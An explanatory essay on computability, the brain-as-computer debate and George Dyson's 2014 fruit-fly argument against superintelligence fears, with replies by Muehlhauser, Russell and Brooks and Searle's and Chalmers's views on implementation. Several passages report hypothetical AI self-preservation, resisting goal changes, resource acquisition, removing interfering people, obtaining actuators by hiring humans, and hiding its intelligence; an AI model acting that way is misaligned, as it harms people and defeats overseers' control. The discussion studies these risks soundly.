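# Is intelligence a computable algorithm? The dispute over brains and digital computers, and what the fruit fly shows about the risk of superintelligence

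## What it means to say that a brain is a computer

Neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers have argued over whether the brain is a kind of computer since the first electronic computers were built in the 1940s, partly because the answer affects how intelligent machines could become. If a computation could produce everything a brain does, computers could in principle reach human-level intelligence, or even superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive work. There may be a limit to machine intelligence if brains do something that no computation can match. In 2014 the historian George Dyson denied that intelligence is an algorithm and concluded that fears of superintelligence should end. Much of the disagreement over claims like this comes from words that have an exact meaning in computer science and a loose one elsewhere.

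A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other cells. When the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold, it usually fires a spike, an electrical pulse that lasts about a thousandth of a second and travels along the cell's output fibre. A synapse is a junction between two neurons. At most synapses, an arriving spike releases a chemical that raises or lowers the next cell's voltage. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. Spikes resemble digital signals because they are all-or-nothing, but the voltages that lead up to them vary continuously.

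### Algorithms and Turing machines

An algorithm is a finite list of exact steps that someone can follow without judgement. Examples are long division and the truth-table test in logic, which determines whether a formula made of "and", "or" and "not" is true in all circumstances by checking it for every combination of true and false values of its variables. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) also requires that the steps produce the result after a finite number of them have been carried out, and that a person could, at least in principle, do the work with only paper and pencil.

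In the 1930s, a "computer" was a clerk who calculated for a living. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, reduced the clerk's work to its essentials. A clerk can tell apart only so many symbols, can take in only so much of the page at a glance, and needs only a limited number of states of mind to keep track of the job. A Turing machine is an imaginary device with the same limits. It has an endless tape of squares, each blank or holding one symbol, a head that scans one square at a time, and a finite set of internal states. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, a table of rules specifies what to print or erase, whether to move one square left or right, and which state comes next.

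Turing's first example prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on for ever. It has four rules:

| State | Scanned square | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blank | print 0, move right | 2 |
| 2 | blank | move right | 3 |
| 3 | blank | print 1, move right | 4 |
| 4 | blank | move right | 1 |

The machine starts in state 1 on an empty tape. It prints 0 on the first square, skips the second, prints 1 on the third, skips the fourth, and is back in state 1 on the fifth. Turing left these gaps because his bigger machines used the squares in between for rough notes. Every square the head reaches in this example is blank, so the state alone determines whether the machine prints 0 or 1 next. A machine that multiplies has a longer table and makes more use of its notes, but it takes the same kinds of steps.

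A number or function is computable if some algorithm can produce it, given unlimited time and memory. For example, π is computable even though its digits never end, because a finite set of instructions can keep generating them one after another.

### One machine for every algorithm, and a question no algorithm answers

Turing next encoded each table as a number. The four rules above become 31332531173113353111731113322531111731111335317, where a 7 ends each rule. A table in this form can be written on a tape for another machine to read, and Turing designed a universal machine that does so. Given the coded table of any other machine, it keeps a record of that machine's tape, state and position, looks up the rule that applies, updates the record, and repeats, producing the same output as the other machine.

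A digital computer is a physical version of this idea with a finite memory. It changes discrete symbols step by step according to a stored program. Phones and supercomputers differ enormously in speed and storage, but given enough time and memory, they can compute the same functions.

There are well-defined problems that no algorithm can solve. The best known is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Any particular program either stops on its input or doesn't, and it is often easy to find out which, but no single algorithm can give the right answer for every program and input.

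Suppose an algorithm, H, could always tell correctly whether a program will stop on a given input. A programmer could then use H to write another program, D, which takes the text of any program as its input. D first uses H to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text. If H outputs "stops", D goes into an endless loop, and if H outputs "runs for ever", D stops. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of whatever H outputs about it. H is wrong about D in both cases, so an infallible H cannot exist.

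The logician Martin Davis put the problem in this form in the 1950s. In 1936 Turing had proved a closely related result, that no general process can determine whether a machine will go on printing figures forever. He used it to show that no algorithm can decide, for every formula of standard first-order logic, whether it is provable. This answered the *Entscheidungsproblem*, or decision problem, in his paper's title.

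These results apply to Turing machines, not to every conceivable machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary machine that takes one moment for its first step, half a moment for its second, a quarter for its third, and so on. It completes infinitely many steps in two moments, so it could solve the halting problem by running a program for that long and checking whether it has halted. Such a machine is logically possible, but that doesn't establish whether a physical system, such as a brain, could do anything similar.

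### From clerks to brains

The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can work out whatever a person can work out by following exact rules. It is named after Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church, who in 1936 independently proposed a definition of calculability that looked very different from Turing's. The two definitions turned out to define the same functions, as did several later ones, and this agreement is a large part of the evidence for the thesis. Turing thought any argument for it must ultimately rest on intuition, but the great majority of logicians accept it.

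The thesis covers a person working by rote, not brains in general. A brain that recognises a face, or steers a fly around a lampshade, is not following written instructions in any obvious sense. It is living matter doing whatever the laws of physics and chemistry make it do. Church's and Turing's arguments do not support claims about simulating physical objects. The philosopher John Searle nevertheless argued from Church's thesis, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, that a computer can simulate anything that can be described precisely enough as a set of steps, and that it follows "trivially" that one can simulate the brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a later version of this passage as an example of confusion about the thesis. Searle's conclusion requires that the brain's workings can be described in this way, and the thesis does not show that they can.

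The missing premise is the physical Church–Turing thesis, the stronger claim that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system. Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, required the simulation to be perfect, a version now known as the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. An ordinary Turing machine cannot perfectly simulate the systems of classical physics, because their states vary continuously while the machine has only separate, countable states. Deutsch therefore replaced it with a universal quantum computer, which is faster at some tasks but computes only those functions of whole numbers that a Turing machine can also compute. For ordinary digital computers, the usual version of the thesis requires only that the simulation can reach any chosen degree of accuracy.

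If a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system as accurately as one likes, it can simulate a brain, because a brain is a finite physical system. Unlike anything in Turing's paper, this premise is a claim about nature. Deutsch compared its standing to that of the conservation of energy, a principle that stands as long as the best-tested theories are consistent with it. On his account, people can build even a pocket calculator because the laws of nature happen to allow machines that add.

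The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the physical thesis as an open question, and critics have specific objections to applying it to brains. Even if some physical process could compute something that no Turing machine can, a sceptic about brain simulation would still have to show that brains use such a process. One candidate in the literature is a computer that exploits the slowing of time by gravity, which does not seem to resemble how brains work.

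### Three things the sentence can mean

"The brain is a digital computer" can mean at least three things. It can mean that the brain is built like a digital computer, with discrete symbols and a stored program. It can mean that a digital computer could simulate the brain. Or it can mean that the mind is a program and the brain is the hardware running it. Searle set out much the same three questions. People in this debate often defend one of these claims with evidence for another.

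A digital computer can simulate a system that is not built like one. A cup of coffee, for example, contains no symbols and no stored program. Suppose it starts at 80°C in a room at 20°C and cools at a rate, per minute, of 10% of the difference between the two temperatures. A computer can calculate this in one-minute steps, taking 10% of the 60-degree difference off 80 to get 74, then 10% of the new 54-degree difference off that to get 68.6, and reaching 63.7 after three minutes. Real coffee cools smoothly, and the exact answer under this law is 64.4. With six-second steps, the computer also gets 64.4. Searle gives the examples of weather systems, the stock market and the pattern of airline flights over Latin America. Evidence that the brain has no stored program therefore counts against the claim that it is built like a digital computer, but not against the claim that a digital computer can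 simulate it.

The claim that the mind is a program is harder to make precise, because it concerns method as well as results. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with two ways of sorting a list. Bubble sort goes through the list repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. Merge sort splits the list, sorts the pieces and combines them. Both compute the same function, because they turn any given list into the same sorted list, but they are different algorithms. Similarly, a computer might give all the answers a person would give but reach them by a different method. Its success would not require the person's mind to be a program, and would be little evidence about whether it is one.

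### Four questions about simulating a brain

The reading about simulation, on which most of the argument over machine intelligence depends, itself runs together four questions.

One question is whether a brain's behaviour is computable, meaning that some program, however long and slow, would respond as the brain does. Where chance plays a part, the program would have to produce the same outcomes with the same probabilities. By itself, the physical Church–Turing thesis bears only on this question.

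A computable problem may still be impractical to solve, since "computable" places no limit on time or memory. In the truth-table test, each extra variable doubles the number of rows, so a formula with 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰ of them, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A machine that checked a billion billion rows a second would need about 40,000 years. The extended Church–Turing thesis is a separate conjecture about efficiency. In one version, if any device computes something in T steps, a Turing machine can do it in at most Tᵏ steps for some fixed k. Quantum computers may well refute it. Even if it holds, the Turing machine can be much slower. If k is 3, a million steps on the original device could become a billion billion. In their classification of objections to machine consciousness, Campero and colleagues separate practical difficulties of this sort from arguments for strict impossibility, and the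 same distinction is useful for intelligence.

Even if a program exists, we may not be able to identify it. Consider a function that gives 1 for every input if it rained on the present site of London on a certain day ten million years ago, and 0 for every input if it did not. The function is computable because one of two one-line programs computes it, but nobody can find out which. A brain poses the same problem on a much larger scale. The physical thesis implies that an accurate program exists, but someone still has to measure or infer the connectome, the strength of each synapse, the rules by which each type of cell responds, and the state of the whole system at the start.

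The last question is whether a simulation has the properties of the thing it simulates. A simulated storm is not wet, and sceptics have long argued that a simulated mind would likewise not be a real mind. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, respond with the example of a simulated calculator, which actually adds when it returns 4 for 2 + 2. A computer model of a storm leaves out the water and moving air that make up a storm, but a simulated calculator keeps the relation between inputs and outputs that makes something a calculation. They argue that the storm example therefore cannot show that a simulated mind is not a mind, because it assumes that minds are like storms.

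Their subject is consciousness, and the disagreement about that remains. For intelligence, in the sense of solving problems, the calculator is the better comparison. If a simulated brain finds a sound chess move or a valid proof, it has really solved the problem, whether or not it is conscious.

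## George Dyson's 2014 argument and the replies to it

Dyson made his argument in a debate about whether advanced AI could endanger humanity. In mid-2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued that people might be unable to control machines much more intelligent than themselves. The entrepreneur Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking gave similar public warnings. That November the literary agent John Brockman published a talk in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier rejected these fears. It appeared on Edge, a website for conversations between scientists and writers, and Brockman invited comments of up to 500 words. Dyson, whose history of early digital computing, *Turing's Cathedral*, had come out in 2012, sent a short one.

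### Lanier's talk

In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) distinguished AI as a set of techniques, which he admired and had worked on himself, from AI as a story about creating a new form of life that will overtake humanity. He did not claim that intelligent machines are impossible, but he thought the story was a religion expressed in technical language, with superintelligence as its god. He also thought the story was harmful because it leads to overpromising, and when the promises fail, funding dries up and careers end.

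It also hides people's work. Researchers spent three decades looking for a compact algorithm that could translate between languages, and failed. Translation programs succeeded from the 1990s by matching new text phrase by phrase against an enormous collection of human translations. The collection needs fresh examples every day because slang and current events change. Lanier argued that companies then present the result as a free-standing intelligence and do not pay the translators it depends on.

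Lanier answered Musk and Hawking directly with a thought experiment in which someone designs a cheap assassination drone that anyone can make on a 3D printer. In one version, teenagers or terrorists print swarms of them and kill people at random. In the other, an AI program takes over the printers and does the same. Lanier saw no important difference between the two. He thought the danger came from the actuator, the part of a system that acts on the physical world, so he wanted society to control actuators instead of worrying about algorithms. He added that no algorithm was yet good enough to run such an attack.

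Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, objected to this in MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"*. He compared it to crediting humanity's control of the planet to human actuators rather than human intelligence. Chimpanzees also have hands, but they don't control the planet. An intelligent program may also be able to obtain actuators that nobody gave it. The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2021) points out in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of objections to worrying about AI, that a program with internet access could hire people, pay them in digital currency or order synthetic DNA. Lanier's proposal would still help against a drone that is easy to recognise and ban, but it would help less when the actuator is an ordinary employee or a bank transfer.

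### Dyson's argument step by step

Dyson's reason for calm had little to do with actuators or religion. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The brain is not a digital computer.
2. Intelligence is not an algorithm.
3. Despite long effort, nobody has built even the intelligence of a fruit fly.
4. Therefore, people should stop fearing superintelligence.

The first two premises are meant to explain the third. If brains are not digital computers and intelligence is not an algorithm, it is no surprise that decades of writing algorithms for digital computers have failed to produce a fly. On this argument, engineers who are that far from a fly must be hopelessly far from a machine that outthinks people.

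The conclusion does not follow from the premises as stated, because the first premise is about how brains are built, not what a digital computer can simulate or solve.

The second premise is harder to interpret. On a strong reading, no algorithm can ever produce intelligent behaviour. That would rule out superintelligence on digital computers, and the fruit fly would only illustrate the point. But a few decades of failure are weak evidence of impossibility, so the strong reading would need a separate proof. Even if true, it would not rule out a superintelligent machine that is not a digital computer.

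On a weaker reading, animals do not become intelligent by following a stored list of instructions. This is plausible and seems to be at least part of what Dyson meant. In a discussion recorded in *AI That Evolves in the Wild* (Dyson, 2019), he said of nervous systems, "There's not an algorithm", and explained that nature builds very intelligent systems without any digital programming. The computer designer Danny Hillis replied that people were mixing up several distinctions, including whether a system stores its algorithm separately or has it built into its structure, and whether it works with continuous or discrete quantities. Like the first premise, the weaker reading leaves open whether an algorithm could do what a brain does.

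The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise. But that premise is about a fly, and the conclusion is about a machine more capable than any human, so the argument needs a further step to connect them. Yampolskiy lists a blunter version among the objections he leaves for future work, which is that robots cannot even do some basic thing, so they certainly cannot endanger humanity.

### What "fruit-fly level" could mean

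A fruit fly's brain is about the size of a poppy seed. With it the fly finds ripe fruit by smell, courts mates, dodges a descending hand and learns to avoid an odour that has come with an electric shock. A machine could be "at fruit-fly level" in three senses:

| Sense | What would count as success | What failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a fly's brain | An emulation: a simulation that reproduces a particular brain's workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour | Brains are hard to measure or to model |
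| Matching a fly's behaviour | A machine that does what a fly does, as reliably, by any method | Perception and movement are hard to engineer |
| Matching the behaviour on a fly's budget | The same abilities in a machine as small as a fly, with as little energy and as little learning | Chips, batteries and training methods are inefficient compared with animals |

A machine can match a fly in one sense but not in another. An emulation that fills a room with computers would copy a fly's brain but use far more space and energy. A drone that avoids obstacles with cameras and ordinary software might match part of a fly's behaviour without copying anything in its brain.

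In 2014 nobody had managed any of the three, so Dyson's premise was true whichever he meant. But its relevance to superintelligence depends heavily on which one he meant. A dangerous machine could fill a data centre and use as much electricity as a town, so the failure to fit a fly's abilities into a milligram of hardware is little evidence against one. The failure to copy a fly's brain matters if copying brains is the only way to build intelligence, and the failure to match a fly's behaviour matters if machines have to master what flies do before they can master what people do.

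### Three candidates for the missing premise

Dyson's argument would be much stronger if machines had to reach insect level before they could reach human level. A machine that had not yet matched a fly would then be at least one stage short of us. Evolution offers some support for this order. Animals sensed and moved for hundreds of millions of years before humans did algebra, and the human brain still has to see, balance and grasp as well. If abstract thought is built from these older abilities, engineers may have to build them first.

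However, computers have not generally followed evolution's order. They were better than people at arithmetic from the start, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, when no robot could cross a cluttered room as well as a fly. A defender of the premise can answer that arithmetic and chess are narrow skills. This is reasonable, so the premise has to be tested on broader intellectual work, such as proving new theorems. Even if the order were fixed, engineers might get from insect abilities to human ones quickly. Evolution took a very long time to do so, but engineers do not have to wait for generations of animals to breed.

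A second way to close the gap is to suppose that intelligence can only be built by copying brains. This fits Dyson's wording best because it makes the claim that brains are not digital computers relevant, since a digital machine would be the wrong material for the copy. It would also put superintelligence a long way off. The machine-learning researcher Michael Jordan, quoted in Utopia or Dystopia's *is ai a myth* (2014), expected that neuroscience would take decades or even hundreds of years to understand the brain's deep principles. Nobody yet knew how neurons store information or what rules they use to compute.

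Jordan argued that engineers could not yet use the brain as a guide and were making progress without one. Several computer scientists made similar observations in January 2015 essays for Edge, excerpted in MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*. Marti Hearst attributed the rapid improvement in speech recognition largely to more data, more storage and faster networks, and little to a better understanding of human thought. Joscha Bach compared AI with aircraft, whose speed was never limited to that of the fastest bird. The analogy shows that a technology can overtake an animal without copying it, but only building intelligent machines could establish that intelligence is like flight in this respect.

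The remaining candidate is a forecast that progress will stay slow because it has been slow so far. This is a fair starting point when there is nothing else to go on, but it is unreliable when the measure of progress is poor or the rate can change. Suppose a technology begins at 0.1% of what it needs and doubles every year. After five years it has reached 3.2%. At the average yearly gain so far, the rest would take more than 150 years, but if the doubling continues it will take only five. The physicist Neil Gershenfeld made this point in the 2015 collection, and added that such curves usually flatten out later, and that the most extreme hopes and fears fade when they do.

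Lanier had criticised the opposite forecast, made by some enthusiasts, that understanding of the brain was growing exponentially and would therefore soon be complete. He called this absurd because nobody knows how far away the goal is, so even accelerating progress does not show when we will reach it. He was right, but for the same reason, slow progress is not good evidence that the goal is far off.

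Slow progress can show only that superintelligence won't arrive soon, not that there is no need to worry about it. Yampolskiy calls the objection "Too Far" and replies that making superintelligence safe might take even longer than building it, in which case the extra time is needed. The strength of this reply depends on the length of the delay. Thirty years may be barely enough for a hard research problem, but if superintelligence is five hundred years away, early work could easily be wasted on the wrong kind of machine.

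### The replies

Participants in the Edge debate disagreed more often about when human-level machine intelligence would arrive than about whether it was possible. Utopia or Dystopia, a blog that surveyed that autumn's sceptics a few weeks later, found none who thought it impossible in theory, and noted that Lanier himself thought humanlike machines likely by around 2100.

MIRI's reply answered three other contributors and did not mention Dyson. The physicist Lee Smolin had complained that people who worried about AI seemed to rely entirely on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Muehlhauser answered that neither MIRI nor Bostrom assumed exponential progress in AI, and that both gave a very wide range of dates for human-level AI. He pointed to a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists, whose median answers gave a 10% chance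 of human-level AI by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070. He and Bostrom both put more probability on later years than these scientists did. They wanted safety work to begin early because they expected it to take several decades.

If the people raising the alarm already thought that human-level AI was probably decades away, Dyson was not going to change their minds by pointing out that nobody had yet built a fly. He would have had to show that human-level AI was far more distant than they supposed, or that it would never arrive.

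Muehlhauser's other two answers were about what a superintelligent machine would do. The psychologist Steven Pinker had asked why an intelligent robot should want to take over the world, since intelligence is the ability to reach goals and does not supply them. Muehlhauser agreed with this view of intelligence but still saw a danger. He argued that a machine whose only goal was to calculate as many digits of π as possible could calculate more by turning everything available into computing equipment, and would have a reason to get rid of people who might interfere. Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, could not see what a program would gain by making itself unalterable. Muehlhauser answered that a machine is more likely to achieve its goal if it still has that goal later on. Dyson's comment does not address either point, because he denied that there was any prospect of such a machine.

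Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a leading AI textbook, joined the discussion late with a comment titled "Of Myths and Moonshine". The title alludes to Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day. Russell later recounted in *Scientific American* that on 11 September 1933 Rutherford said anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". The next day another physicist, Leo Szilard, thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell used the episode against Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had suggested in the same exchange that AI might be centuries away. Russell wrote that a new idea may refute an expert's dismissal within hours.

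The story shows that past failure does not prove future failure. It is less useful for estimating how likely a breakthrough is, because Russell chose it knowing how it ended. By contrast, physicists have been trying to generate power from controlled nuclear fusion since the 1950s, and it has taken far longer than the optimists hoped. Even in Szilard's case, five and a half years passed between his idea of a chain reaction and the experiment that opens Russell's comment. In that experiment, on 3 March 1939, Szilard saw uranium atoms split and release the neutrons that a chain reaction needs. Russell did not claim that the parallel proved anything about AI. In his view, concern needs only a convincing argument that the chance of disaster is more than infinitesimal.

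Russell's own argument for concern was about the quality of a machine's decisions. A machine looks for the actions that best achieve the objective people give it. If the outcome depends on many variables and the objective covers only some of them, the machine will often push the others to extremes. For example, a system might run a factory with instructions to maximise profit and none about the river outside. If dumping a tonne of waste saves even a penny, the most profitable plan is to dump every tonne. A more capable system finds such savings more reliably. Russell added that a capable system would also try to stay in operation and acquire resources, because both help with almost any task.

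This argument requires the machine to make good decisions and have access to a world full of screens and infrastructure connected to the internet. The machine doesn't need to fly, smell or find a mate. Dyson's fruit fly is relevant only if making good decisions on that scale depends on abilities that flies have and machines lack.

Brooks, known for his insect-like walking robots, was the most forceful sceptic among the roboticists. In his 2015 essay for Edge, which MIRI also excerpts, he argued that people mistake a machine's performance for competence. Image-labelling programs had recently learned to describe a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy, as a person would. But a person can usually also guess what the baby will do if someone takes the toy away, and the programs of the time could not. Brooks thought that fears of runaway AI rested on this mistake and were "not even remotely well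 grounded". He compared them to seeing a more efficient car engine and concluding that faster-than-light travel was near.

Brooks's warning is sound for any one achievement, but it also weakens Dyson's argument. Abilities that go together in animals may come separately in machines, so failure at a fly's tasks does not show that a machine is generally stupid, just as success at labelling photographs does not show that it is generally intelligent. Brooks also gives a good example of how hard it is to forecast from slow progress. Backpropagation trains an artificial neural network, a program made of many simple connected units, by working backwards from its errors to adjust the strength of each connection. It took thirty years to get from this method to the image-labelling programs, and during that time many researchers were sure that it had no future. They were wrong, although Brooks thought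 they could easily have been right, since everyone knew that brains do not learn this way.

Brooks also had doubts about the science of brains. In *The Cul-de-Sac of the Computational Metaphor* (Brooks, 2019), he asked whether digital thinking had led researchers into a dead end in their attempts to understand animals as machines. This view is close to Dyson's first premise. Because the premise is about what animals are like, a researcher can accept it and still expect computers to become very capable.

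### Dyson's warnings about analog machines

Dyson had long believed that machines could be intelligent in some form. In *Evolutionary Idea*, a newspaper column from the late 1990s, Weber reports Dyson's view that an alien intelligence already existed on Earth as a mass of communicating computers, and that people who saw computers as a threat to human primacy were missing the point.

Within a few months of the fruit-fly comment, Dyson published the much less reassuring *Analog...The Revolution That Dares Not Speak Its Name* (Dyson, 2015). In it, he argued that no single deterministic machine, meaning one whose every step follows from the step before, will ever think as people do. Networks of such machines were "a different question". He wrote that at least one network had already learned to think, presumably meaning the brain. He expected the same process, without a brain's limits on time,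 energy and storage, to lead eventually to "a machine that believes people cannot think", a phrase he took from the mathematician I. J. Good. He advised people to worry less about digital computers and more about analog ones.

Dyson used "analog computation" to mean computation with continuously varying quantities, such as voltage or the frequency of a neuron's pulses. Dyson (2019), in *The Third Law*, illustrates the difference between digital and analog with two ways to find the middle of a road. A digital method is to measure the width, for example in centimetres, and divide by two, which gives an answer to the nearest unit. An analog method is to stretch a string across the road and fold it in half. Dyson admits in the same essay that there is no precise boundary between the two, but he still holds that every living cell contains a stored-program computer, in its genetic system, and that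 brains are not computers of this kind.

In the essay, Dyson worries about control. His example is a company that gives drivers a live traffic map in exchange for their speed and position. The drivers use the map to choose their routes, their choices change the traffic, and the map changes in turn. Soon the system is directing the traffic, although no one controls it and no line of code describes what the whole system will do. Dyson regards large systems like this as analog computers that run on digital parts, because their behaviour depends on the pattern and frequency of connections, not on the meaning of any particular string of bits. He expects the next revolution in computing to come from systems that digital programming no longer controls.

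The title refers to the last of what Dyson presents as three laws of artificial intelligence. The first, from the cybernetics pioneer Ross Ashby, is that an effective controller must be as complex as the thing it controls. The second, from the mathematician John von Neumann, is that the simplest complete description of a complex system is the system itself. The third, Dyson's own, is that any system complicated enough to be intelligent is too complicated to understand. He offers no proof, so it is best taken as a conjecture.

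Dyson argues that "it is entirely possible to build something without understanding it," and he thinks this applies to brains too. He therefore does not think the third law should reassure people who believe there is nothing to fear until somebody understands intelligence. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan had described a mild form of this in the 2015 Edge collection. Programmers understand each step of the programs they write, but a machine takes billions of steps, and the resulting chess moves or driving manoeuvres are not evident from the code.

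This loophole removes much of the reassurance in the 2014 argument. If superintelligence required a science of the brain, slow progress in neuroscience would provide some safety margin. Without that requirement, engineers might stumble on an intelligent design through training, trial and error or scale, and the difficulty of explaining a fly's brain would not slow them down. Copying a brain would still take detailed measurements, but the copy could work before anyone understood why.

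In 2014 Dyson dismissed the fear of intelligent algorithms on digital computers, and he later warned of analog systems, so he did not strictly contradict himself. But in his 2015 essay he allowed that an analog machine might run "as higher-level processes on a substrate of digital components". If so, knowing that a computer is digital is not enough to judge whether to fear what runs on it. Large neural networks are hard to classify in his scheme. They run on digital chips, and in 2019 Dyson still described most neural networks as digital simulations of the real thing. Yet their abilities lie in the strengths of their connections, which no programmer wrote, and this is close to how he described an analog computer.

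Dyson held to the distinction in another essay, "Childhood's End", which Boing Boing's *George Dyson* (2019) quotes. He advised anyone looking for true intelligence, autonomy and control in machines to look to analog computing. When Hillis suggested later that year that Dyson was making too much of the contrast, he cheerfully agreed. He was more serious about the danger, describing himself as more suspicious than Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who had warned in 1949 about control systems escaping human control.

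Dyson told the same meeting that people are mistaken to doubt that real AI exists because nobody has proved it, since a lack of proof does not prove absence. Yet his fruit-fly argument had itself inferred absence from a lack of evidence. He also proposed that a truly intelligent machine would be clever enough to hide its intelligence. No observation could count against this proposal, so it gives no reason to believe in hidden machine minds. But anyone who accepts it cannot also be reassured by the lack of a visible fruit-fly intelligence.

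In 2023 Dyson signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable language model. Skeptic magazine names him among more than 33,000 signatories, along with Musk and Russell, and quotes the letter's question about whether to "risk loss of control of our civilization". Dyson had worried about loss of control for years, though we can't tell from his signature which of the letter's arguments persuaded him. However, the systems that the letter asked laboratories to stop training were neural networks running on digital computers.

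## Searle and Epstein: is "computer" a true description of the brain?

In his 1990 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, John Searle argued that neuroscientists could not test Dyson's first premise, that the brain is not a digital computer, because calling the brain a digital computer is too unclear to be either true or false. Searle was already known for the Chinese Room, a 1980 thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese follows a program's instructions for answering questions in Chinese, and gives good answers without understanding a word. There he had assumed that computers manipulate symbols, but in the 1990 address he asked what makes anything a symbol.

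### Searle's argument

By the usual definition, a digital computer manipulates symbols, such as 0s and 1s. Physically it contains voltages, and engineers decide which voltage counts as which symbol. It doesn't have to use voltages, and Searle quotes writers who point out that a computer could be made of water pipes, or of pigeons trained to peck. A carburettor can also be made of different materials, such as brass or steel, but only ones that let it produce a particular physical effect, while a computer only needs states that somebody can treat as symbols.

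A simple circuit illustrates the problem. Suppose its output voltage is high only when both of its input voltages are high. If high stands for 1 and low for 0, the circuit computes "and", because the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If high stands for 0 and low for 1, the same circuit, physically unchanged, computes "or", because the output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1.

Searle concluded that people assign computation to physical things rather than discover it in them. A heart pumps blood whatever anyone thinks about it, but a chair-shaped rock functions as a chair only for someone who uses it as one. Searle thought computers were like chairs in this respect.

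Searle's best-known example was the wall behind him. He claimed that its molecules move in so many ways that some pattern in their movements has the same structure as WordStar, a word processor popular in the 1980s. The wall is therefore running WordStar under the textbook definition, and a big enough wall is running every program, including any that the brain runs. If that is right, we learn nothing about the brain by calling it a computer. Searle suspected that a stricter definition could exclude the wall, but he thought the deeper problem would remain, because even an ordinary computer's physical states are symbols only to the people who interpret them.

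Searle therefore thought that explaining the brain as a computer required a hidden interpreter. The neuroscientist David Marr described vision as turning the flat pattern of light on the retina into a three-dimensional description of the scene. Searle asked who reads the description. If the answer is a little person inside the head, or homunculus, the theory has not explained vision, because the little person must also be able to see.

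The philosopher Daniel Dennett replied that no little person is needed. A machine can multiply six by eight by adding sixes, and it can add by changing binary digits, which takes only switches that flip between two positions and need no intelligence. Searle answered that someone must still count one position as 0 and the other as 1. Without that person, he thought, a visual system computes no more than a nail does. We could say that a nail uses the force of the hammer and the density of the wood to compute how far to travel, but this would not help us understand hammering.

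Searle also denied that finding a program that behaves like the brain would explain how the brain works. His word processor imitated a typewriter very well, but nobody concluded that typewriters run word-processing software. When biologists found which cells in a frog's eye respond to the moving edges of small objects, nobody complained that they had described only the frog's hardware and still had to find its program.

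Searle still thought that computers can simulate brains, and he said somebody might already have simulated the frog's bug detectors. But he objected to the further claim that the frog runs the same program.

### Why a wall does not run a word processor

The wall is the easiest part of Searle's argument to attack. Hilary Putnam had defended a similar claim in more detail in 1988. He offered a proof that every ordinary object implements every finite-state automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and a rule for which state follows which. The philosopher David Chalmers challenged this kind of claim in a reply to Putnam, *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), which explains the proof using a rock and an automaton that switches back and forth between two states, A and B.

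The rock's exact physical condition never repeats, because changing radiation and gravity always affect it slightly. Putnam divides the time from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven one-minute stages. He labels the rock's condition "A" in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes and "B" in the other three. Under these labels the rock has gone through the sequence ABABABA, as the automaton would. With other labels, it would match any other automaton.

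Chalmers objected that the labels describe only what happened on one occasion. To implement the automaton, the rock would have to be organised so that any A state would lead to a B state. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock might have entered a condition that has no label. An automaton may also have states it does not visit on a particular run, and the rock would need counterparts for those too.

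Chalmers conceded that some objects would pass even this test. An object with a reliable clock and a dial (a part that stays in whatever position it starts in) can match any automaton that has no inputs. He took this to show that such automata are too simple to describe a mind, because they can only go through a fixed sequence of states, like a wind-up toy. A thinking system must be able to respond differently to different events.

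The difference is clear even in a machine with two states, such as a lamp with one button. Pressing the button switches the lamp from off to on or from on to off, and if nobody presses it, the lamp stays as it is. Suppose someone presses the button during the first and third minutes, and a follower of Putnam labels the successive conditions of a wall to match the lamp at the start of each minute:

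| Minute | Lamp at the start | Button during the minute | Condition of the wall | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | pressed | W1 | "off" |
| 2 | on | not pressed | W2 | "on" |
| 3 | on | pressed | W3 | "on" |
| 4 | off | not pressed | W4 | "off" |

The labels match everything the lamp did, but they would have failed if nobody had pressed the button in the first minute. The lamp would still have been off in the second minute, while the wall would have gone on to W2, whose label is "on". The lamp follows a rule that covers four cases, a press or no press in each of its two states, but the wall matches only the cases that came up, in the order they came up. WordStar has vastly more cases, and to count as running it, a wall that matched an afternoon's typing would also have to match what the program would have done if the typist had hit a different key.

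A defender of the wall could choose a wall that keeps a separate mark for every press. Each possible history of presses would then leave the wall in a different condition, which the defender could label in advance. Chalmers admitted that this works for simple automata if the object also has a dial and gives the right outputs. He therefore proposed a stricter test for systems whose states have parts, as those of computers and brains do. Each part must correspond to its own region of the object, and the rules must hold for every combination of parts.

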